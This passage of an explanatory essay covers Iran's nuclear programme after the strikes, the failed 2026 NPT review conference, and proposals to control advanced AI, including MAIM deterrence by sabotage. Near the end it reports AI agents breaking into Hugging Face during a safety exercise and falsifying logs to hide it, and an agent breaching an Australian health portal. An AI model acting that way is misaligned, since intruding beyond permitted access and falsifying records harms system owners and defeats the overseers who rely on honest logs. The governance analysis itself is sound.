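Talks have not made up for the Council's inaction. Araghchi and the American envoy Steve Witkoff held indirect contacts in New York on 21 September, and President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification as part of a wider agreement. But on 12 November Trump suggested the United States did not need an agreement to end the war. The next day Grossi urged Iran to let inspectors return gradually.

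### Delay or blindness

Supporters and critics of the strikes agree on most of these facts. They disagree about what would have happened if nobody had attacked.

| | Strikes delayed a programme that diplomacy had not ended | Strikes removed the inspection that made the programme visible |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Uranium at 60% before the strikes; wrecked plants after them | 440.9 kg that nobody can find; almost no inspections |
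| What it assumes would have happened without strikes | Talks would have failed, and Iran would have built a bomb too quickly for anyone to respond | Inspectors would have stayed and given warning in time for others to act |
| What would count against it | A bomb made in secret from the surviving uranium | Proof that Iran had already decided to build a bomb, or had a hidden plant, before June 2025 |

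The Israeli analyst Citrinowicz (2026) presents the case for the first reading in *Significant achievements — Yet Iran's nuclear challenge remains unresolved*. Iran was a short technical step from weapons-grade uranium, and he says intelligence showed parallel progress on building a weapon. If so, a decision by Iran's Supreme Leader might have produced a bomb before other governments could agree on a response. But Gabbard's testimony is evidence against this reading, and Iran had stayed near the threshold for four years without crossing it.

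An article in War on the Rocks supports the second reading, arguing that the ruins give Iran cover to rebuild in secret and that without inspectors nobody has a baseline for detecting it. It also warns that neighbours may react, quoting the Saudi crown prince's statement that his country would have to get a bomb if Iran did. This reading holds only if inspectors were able to give useful warning, which was much easier when Iran needed a year to make bomb material than when it needed a week.

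Some invented numbers show how much depends on that. Suppose there was a 10% chance each year that Iran would try to build a bomb, and that with inspectors present others would have noticed and stopped 90% of attempts. The chance of a surprise bomb was then 1% a year. Suppose also that without inspectors, intelligence agencies would catch only 30% of attempts. The strikes then made a surprise bomb less likely only if they cut the chance that an unnoticed attempt would succeed to below one in seven. If being attacked also doubled the chance that Iran would try, they had to cut it to below one in fourteen. But if inspectors would have given useful warning of only half the attempts, the chance of a surprise bomb before the strikes was 5% a year. In that case, cutting the chance of success to five in seven would have been enough to break even, provided the strikes made Iran no more likely to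 try.

Nobody outside Iran can estimate these numbers with confidence, and the loss of inspection has made that harder. The physical damage is well established, so some delay is very likely. Whether the delay outweighs the loss of the knowledge that inspections provided depends on what Iran does with the surviving uranium. The Iraqi case gives some reason for pessimism, since Iraq also lost a visible facility and then worked in secret. Iran starts from a much stronger position than Iraq did in 1981, with trained experts and material already close to weapons grade. However, its enemies have shown that they will attack again, whereas Israel never repeated the Osirak raid.

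Both readings start the comparison in 2025. If it starts in 2018 instead, the alternative to bombing was an agreement that Iran was keeping when the United States left it. That agreement would still have barred Iran from holding any uranium enriched to 60% in June 2025. Its limits on centrifuges would have begun to expire soon afterwards, so the United States would have had to negotiate a new agreement or face a faster programme in the 2030s. But it would have made that choice with inspectors in place and about a year's warning.

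### The third failed review conference

The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet about every five years to review it. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that diplomats from 130 states met in New York for four weeks until 22 May 2026 and could not agree on a final document. Paragraph 15 of the last draft said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward, so no state formally blocked it.

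The two previous conferences had failed over similar complaints by a few states. In 2015 the United States objected to a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Under consensus, a state can also reject any sentence about its own conduct, as Russia did in 2022 when it objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station it had occupied.

The need for consensus also weakened the draft before it failed. The text shrank from 13 pages to 8 as Viet removed passages that someone opposed. References to North Korea's nuclear weapons and to the Ukrainian plant disappeared, apparently because of Russian objections. The five recognised nuclear powers disagreed about much else, but they worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists deletions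 on no first use of nuclear weapons, on modernising arsenals and on halting the production of bomb material. Consensus favours states that want weaker commitments, because any one state can block a commitment by refusing to agree to it. The majority did win one argument, keeping a call to ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests after the United States tried to delete it.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, noted that the treaty's legal obligations remained after the failure and said that members had found the process inclusive. The conference therefore had some procedural legitimacy even though it produced nothing. However, the American delegate said that it might have marked the end of the review process's relevance. Three failures in a row also make it harder to persuade states without nuclear weapons that their side of the bargain is worth keeping, since the reviews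 are their main chance to press the nuclear powers on disarmament.

The conference's rules allow members to decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote if efforts at consensus fail, but members have avoided doing so. A vote would not have bound the United States or Iran, just as the General Assembly's 1948 vote did not bind the Soviet Union. It could have recorded how many governments objected to both Iran's treatment of the inspectors and the bombing of the sites they inspected.

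## 2023 to 2026: proposals for the control of advanced AI

Governments have no treaty for advanced AI like the one nuclear inspectors work under, which nearly every state has joined. They also have no agreed measure of when AI becomes dangerous, whereas nuclear inspectors know roughly how much uranium makes a bomb. Most proposals for controlling advanced AI concern superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. Developers might lose control of such a system, which would endanger everyone, including their own country. Or they might keep control of it and help their government dominate all the others. A state therefore has reason to fear a rival building superintelligence, whether or not the rival can control it.

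### The main designs

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, proposed an authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would inspect and audit any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could restrict the release of a system. António Guterres said the next month that he favoured the idea. Robert Trager and colleagues developed a version in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) in which the organisation would certify countries instead of companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries. The import ban is similar to the trade measure in the Montreal Protocol, and it too would work only once enough large economies had joined.

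In a joint project, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, several states would develop advanced AI together, whereas an inspection agency would leave development to companies and governments. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed that an international consortium be the only body allowed to build the most advanced systems. Their plan resembles the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, and its members would face the same dispute over who controlled the majority.

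In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation, published a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, which MIRI's leaders expect would kill everyone if built with present methods. The United States and China would lead the treaty's members. Nobody could train an AI system with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of the estimated figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, the leading AI chips of 2023, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would take about five years to reach the cap.

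Better methods would weaken a fixed cap. If they cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, after three years a training run at the cap would achieve as much as one 27 times larger does today. So the draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors would find this ban much harder to check, because they can count chips but can't easily tell what a mathematician with an ordinary computer is working on.

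Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described a coalition of leading states in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Unlike the other designs, his doesn't need China's consent. Democracies would secure the supply of chips, keep them from adversaries and build powerful AI first. They would then use it to gain military superiority and offer a share of the AI's benefits to countries that supported them.

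The table compares these designs with deterrence by sabotage, in which states threaten to disable one another's projects.

| Design | Who decides | Who consents | Who verifies | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards agency | Members set standards and the agency judges compliance | Each member | The agency's inspectors | Members, mainly through trade |
| Joint project | Its governing board | The founding states | Its own staff, with inspectors elsewhere | Member governments |
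| Treaty halting superintelligence | Members, led by the United States and China | Members, though the limits reach others too | A shared technical body and national intelligence agencies | Members, by trade measures, sabotage or force |
| Coalition of leading states | The coalition | The coalition only | Its intelligence agencies | The coalition, through chips and military strength |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Each state able to attack | Nobody | Spies, and perhaps inspectors later | Each state able to attack |

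### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) rejected both a race for monopoly and a voluntary halt. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI. In November 2024 a US congressional commission had called for a government programme to build advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that satellites would easily spot the site, that many of the best researchers would be Chinese nationals, and that China would not wait passively for the United States to win. They rejected a voluntary halt because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because neither side could check that the other had stopped.

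In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues argued that the great powers are already in a situation they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which any state that makes a bid for dominance through AI must expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. The rivals would start with spying. They could then use hackers or blackmailed insiders to damage a system during training in ways that looked like ordinary faults. If they escalated further, they could launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues thought the missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

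Defending against all this would be expensive. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that deterrence can begin as soon as states recognise that they are all vulnerable, without long treaty negotiations.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas sabotage would stop a project that has not yet harmed anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accepted this difference and compared their scheme with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Legally, most of the scheme would be preventive, not pre-emptive. They answered that a bid for total dominance could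 itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. This stretches the Charter's words "if an armed attack occurs" a long way, since training an AI system is not an attack, whatever its owner later does with it.

### Seeing the danger in time

A government that means to sabotage only dangerous AI projects must be able to identify them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) pointed out that chips and data centres, the easiest things to watch, may be poor measures of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1 that rivalled leading American ones at a much lower cost, partly because of better algorithms. Senior American officials said it surprised them. A rival might also make a breakthrough faster than spies could report it, or spread its work over many laboratories. The spying could also look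 like an attempt to steal the technology.

False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a government's rival is making a secret bid for dominance. The government's spies would raise the alarm in 90% of such cases, but also in 10% of the years when nothing unusual was happening. Only about a third of their alarms would be correct, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit an ordinary project. If inspectors cut the false alarm rate to 1%, about five in six alarms would be correct.

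The risk of a mistaken attack also grows with the number of rivals. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can expect an attack if even one rival thinks the state's project poses an unacceptable risk. If three rivals each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a safe project, the chance of a mistaken attack is about 27%. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, but here the drastic step is the sabotage.

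Hendrycks and Khoja replied that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopted their scheme. This is a fair answer to critics who assume there would be no sabotage without the scheme, because a frightened government might bomb a data centre anyway. But Hendrycks and Khoja also wanted international norms to become more accepting of such attacks, and governments that thought sabotage normal would probably attack on weaker evidence.

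### Thresholds

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and so produce ever better AI researchers. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by a MIRI researcher, tested the scheme against conditions for successful deterrence and found that this line was its weakest part. The line comes very late, since a state that reached it might be close to a decisive advantage. Because AI tools speed up research gradually, a state could also approach it in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. A model built for ordinary programming may also turn out to be good at AI research.

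The reply was that rivals would have time to act, because most forecasts put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. For example, the United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to bring down its power grid.

The comparison with the power grid is weak, because a national blackout is obvious to everyone and automated research is not. Recent events have also made the line harder to use. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports on a forum in Hong Kong in the days after 30 November 2026, where the moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, said that AI had already begun to improve itself in the industry. If any AI contribution to AI research crosses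 the line, companies have already crossed it and no missile strikes have followed. If only research with no human involvement crosses it, a foreign intelligence agency could hardly tell when the last human stopped contributing.

### Would sabotage deter, and would it escalate?

Sabotage may only delay a project, because developers save copies of a system during training and can return to one made before the damage. MIRI's essay notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games its author had seen, the American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued at a slower pace. The author admitted that this was a small sample.

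Suppose a successful bid for superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, and a sabotaged one loses it 10 in wasted money. The state gains on average from trying unless sabotage succeeds more than 91% of the time. If rivals also threaten punishment that would make a sabotaged state lose another 50, the figure falls to 63%. Punishment makes the threat stronger, but it means attacking things other than the project, which could turn a dispute over a data centre into a war.

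Fear of losing makes deterrence harder still. If a state expects to lose 50 when a rival develops advanced AI first, the certainty of losing 10 to sabotage won't persuade it to stay out of the race. Each side will therefore hold back only if it believes the other is deterred. Otherwise, it is under pressure to strike early. AI Frontiers described a spiral in which each government expects to be attacked as soon as its rival thinks it is close to advanced AI, and so considers attacking first.

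Hendrycks and Khoja answered that deterrence can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Threats tied to the riskiest methods might persuade such a state to use safer ones. Protecting its data centres would also take money and time, and if it fortified them and refused to talk, other states would have good evidence of hostile intentions.

A government can have innocent reasons for fortifying a data centre, which the last point overlooks. If rivals had threatened its data centres, it would want to protect them even if it had no ambition to dominate anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves wanted AI companies to guard their systems closely so that terrorists could not steal them. The precautions that keep out criminals and disloyal employees also work against foreign intelligence services, so it is hard to prevent theft while staying open to foreign sabotage.

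### Does deterrence replace agreement?

Hendrycks and colleagues thought the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI's essay called this circular. A state can't credibly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a line unless it can tell when the line has been crossed, and it needs the inspections to tell. The way out would be to threaten to attack visible targets, such as ordinary data centres or even power stations, until the rival let inspectors in. That would be blackmail on a scale with few precedents, and a government that gave way might well cheat.

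The objection is weaker if states already have some intelligence. A government that could see part of a rival's programme might threaten enough to win a few inspections, then use what it learned to press for more. The bigger difficulty is that nearly all the measures that Hendrycks and colleagues said would keep deterrence stable need other states to cooperate. States would announce their ladders of escalation, build data centres away from cities, keep chips out of the hands of reckless regimes, and reach formal understandings not to fortify their data centres, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. They might also use AI inspectors that would examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it broke the rules.

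By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja had written that the minimal form of deterrence needs no treaty, but that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. Most of what would make deterrence safe therefore depends on agreement between states. Deterrence could also help states reach an agreement, and Hendrycks and Khoja called it an "organic pathway toward cooperation". If governments know that a secret project would probably fail, they face less of a commitment problem, because a rival gains less by breaking its promise.

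Supporters of a treaty also rely on force. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in TIME that countries which agreed to stop should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The plans therefore differ mainly over when to threaten force. MIRI's essay proposes a much earlier threshold, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Chip factories and large data centres are easier to see than the results of research, but an earlier threshold would give up more of the benefits of AI.

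Deterrence would give a say only to states with strong cyber forces or long-range missiles, a serious flaw in its legitimacy that better spying would not fix. Brazil or Nigeria could suffer as much as China from a runaway AI system or a war over one, but could neither stop a project nor object to an attack. A treaty would not have to give them an equal vote, but they could at least choose whether to sign it.

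### Force against a state that never joined

MIRI's draft agreement to halt work on superintelligence would allow members to take "protective actions", including sabotage and military strikes, against anyone close to developing it, member or not. Members could, for example, act against a country that had refused to sign and was building a data centre large enough to break the agreement's limit. Under the draft, they should try other measures first unless there is no time.

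Treaty law gives the members no right to bomb a data centre in a non-member state. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it, and members can't give one another permission to attack a third country. They could not plead necessity either, because international law doesn't accept necessity as an excuse for breaching its most basic rules, of which the ban on aggression is the usual example. A strike would be lawful if the Security Council had authorised it or if the target state had begun an armed attack, but building a data centre is not an armed attack.

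The moral case for striking a state that has not signed the treaty is that its project might kill people in other countries, who never agreed to bear the danger. Consent protects a state's control over its own affairs, but such a project is not only its own affair. If refusing to sign made a state immune, developers could move there, and the treaty would only change where the dangerous work took place. Members that had given up their own projects could also fairly object if a non-member used their restraint to overtake them. Even Morgenthau's claim that a government may not sacrifice its own people would seem to permit member governments to strike, if the danger were certain.

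But the danger would be uncertain, because experts disagree about whether superintelligence would escape control and how much computing it would take to build. A foreign government might sincerely believe that its system was safe, which makes its refusal harder to dismiss than that of a state holding out for a trade concession. A strike might kill technicians, guards and others who had no part in the decision. The members would also have set the limit themselves, possibly at a level that preserved their advantages. That would repeat the inequality of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, except that India could stay out of that treaty without facing a standing threat of attack.

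Members would also apply a right to strike unequally. They could bomb a small country but would hardly dare to bomb Russia, even though a nuclear power might be the most dangerous holdout. Yudkowsky addressed this problem in his 2023 article and said that states should accept some risk of nuclear war to stop a large training run, but few governments would. A country that expected an attack would have reason to hide its work, as Iraq did after the Osirak raid.

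Treaty members would usually have alternatives to force. Few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, and Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply for months or years. If the main chip-making countries had joined the treaty, a country outside it would struggle to get enough chips for a large data centre. Force would then be a last resort only against a state that had stockpiled chips or learned to make its own.

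A treaty can't give its members authority over a state that never joined. The case for using force against such a state would be strongest if the Security Council had already adopted a general limit, as it did for smugglers in Resolution 1540, and independent inspectors had confirmed the danger. The state would also need to have been offered membership on fair terms, including a share of the benefits of permitted AI. A strike without these conditions might still be justified as self-protection if the alternative really were extinction. The attackers would then have had a liberty to act, but no right to be obeyed. They would owe the injured country an account of their evidence, and compensation if that evidence proved wrong.

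### What governments have agreed

None of the large proposals has come close to being adopted. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, met in Britain and acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. By the Paris summit of February 2025, the organisers had replaced "safety" in the title with "action", and Chesterman notes that many attendees thought it resembled a trade show. He also writes that there was no interest in ambitious institutions at the United Nations summit of September 2024, and no money for them.

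That summit led to an International Scientific Panel and a global dialogue on AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed, and Chesterman says that the panel first met in July. The panel can assess evidence, but it has no power to inspect laboratories. Its members, like the astronomers who track asteroids, have only theoretical authority, and companies own much of the best evidence about AI.

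The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have meanwhile begun to discuss AI with each other. China's commerce ministry said they held their first dialogue on the subject in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz reported that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

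VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a report that nearly 700 agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. The agents ran on OpenAI's models, so if they had entered a Chinese power company instead, China might have taken the intrusion for an American attack. A quick and credible explanation over such a channel could prevent retaliation, which would benefit both governments without giving either an advantage over the other.

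According to *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article on Wallstreetcn by an account linked to China's state broadcaster, Chinese negotiators wanted the November round to settle how the two governments would classify risks, which incidents they would report and how quickly, and what should happen if either failed to report. The American aims were more modest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release and on keeping people in command, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The same article quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

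Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, at a summit of Pacific economies. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports Bessent's statement that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision, and adds that neither government had explained how anyone would check this. The separate dialogue on AI was due later that month, on 27 November according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for that month. Both articles appeared before the planned date, so they cannot show whether the meeting took place.

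At the Shenzhen summit, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump said there that AI had some bad elements which needed careful handling, but that the United States opposed regulation that would stifle it. Bloomberg quoted him as rejecting "any form of robust regulation", whereas Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* says he rejected "globalist" regulation, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also describes the remark as about global rules. The difference matters because a president who objects only to global rules could still accept strict American ones, or a deal with China that left out the United Nations.

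In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai, and presented it partly as a way to give developing countries a larger role. Hosting it would also give China considerable influence. Other governments have tried to act without the two leaders, the United States and China. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither leader signed. Two weeks later Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, Al Jazeera reported. As with his emergency platform, governments will decide whether to do so.

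### Who "we" are

Writers often say that "we" must govern AI. Chesterman, reviewing a book of more than 600 pages by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, found the word over 400 times and asked whom it referred to. In 2024 the United Nations found that only the seven wealthy states of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important international initiatives on AI, while a hundred states had joined none. A framework endorsed by those seven would have the consent of a small and unusual part of the world.

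Wider membership would help, but Chesterman sees a deeper difficulty in the power of a few private companies, which decide what advanced systems to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release them. He calls their leaders "silicon sovereigns". In the United Nations' 2024 digital agreement, states committed themselves to making their laws on digital technology respect human rights, but only "called on" companies to respect those rights.

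A state's consent still matters because the state can license companies within its borders, deny them customers, and control the chips they need. American limits on chip exports have constrained Chinese developers for years. But Chesterman points out that such power depends on who holds office. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to the model weights of some advanced AI systems, and the next administration declined to enforce the rule. Similarly, one American president lifted sanctions on Iran and the next reimposed them. An American president's promise about what American companies will do may last no longer than his term.

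Governments can agree to share information about AI incidents and still not learn of the incidents themselves. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that before the incident channel could work, both governments would need laws requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. In Australia, for example, an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal in June 2026, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age. If American officials had learned no sooner, they could not have used a hotline to report the breach to another government for those three months.

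Companies could join agreements, as they did in Paris, where they outnumbered the countries. This would include the people who have the information, but it would also give companies a formal role that most governments lack. Companies answer to their owners and customers, and even if their staff sincerely want to protect humanity, nobody outside the company chose them to do it. In early 2026 the American defence department clashed with Anthropic over Amodei's request that it not use the company's Claude model for lethal decisions or mass surveillance of Americans. Many people would prefer his limits to the department's, but neither they nor the government had given him the authority to set them, and another company could have set looser ones.

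Chinese experts raised a similar objection after Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman published essays on 30 November urging more caution in AI development. DonanımHaber reports that Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said at the Hong Kong forum that evidence and market conditions should determine the pace, not appeals from powerful people with their own interests. He nonetheless favoured safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Aviation is a useful model because the law requires airlines and manufacturers to report incidents.

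In Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the United States and China next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement that set duties for companies and let inspectors check compliance would achieve much more than a promise between presidents. Public tests would also help. Chesterman notes that in mid-2026 the American government's checks on advanced models were voluntary and its process for measuring them was classified, so foreign governments could not judge which tests a model had passed.

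### Where the nuclear analogy holds

The comparison between AI and uranium is strongest for chips. They are physical objects that few factories can make, and training a leading model takes a very large number of them in buildings that use a great deal of power. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed tracking chips much as governments track nuclear weapons material. Civilian and military uses overlap for both chips and uranium, so an inspector learns little from the owner's stated intentions.

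The comparison with nuclear material fails once developers have trained a system. They can copy it in minutes, which is impossible with plutonium, and hide it on ordinary-looking equipment. A limit on computing power is also a much rougher guide to danger than a limit on uranium, because new methods keep changing what a given amount of computing power can achieve. Developers can also improve a system after training, which makes a single inspection less informative.

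An AI system that its makers can't control would first threaten the state that built it. This gives every government a selfish reason for restraint that it doesn't have with bombs, which strengthen their owner while in storage. By Grieco's reasoning, rivals should cooperate more readily against a danger that threatens them about equally. This helps only if leaders believe in the danger, and many think falling behind is the greater risk. At the Hong Kong forum, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, put development above everything else, though he accepted limits on systems that could change their own goals.

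The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is an encouraging precedent for most countries but a poor one for those leading AI development. It let the superpowers keep their nuclear weapons and required little of most other states. Those states could likewise promise not to build superintelligence without giving up much, particularly if they received access to safer AI in return. A halt would require far more of the United States and China, which would have to stop work that each hopes will put it ahead. In that respect, a halt resembles the Baruch Plan more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although this time neither country yet has the decisive weapon that it would be asking the other to give up.
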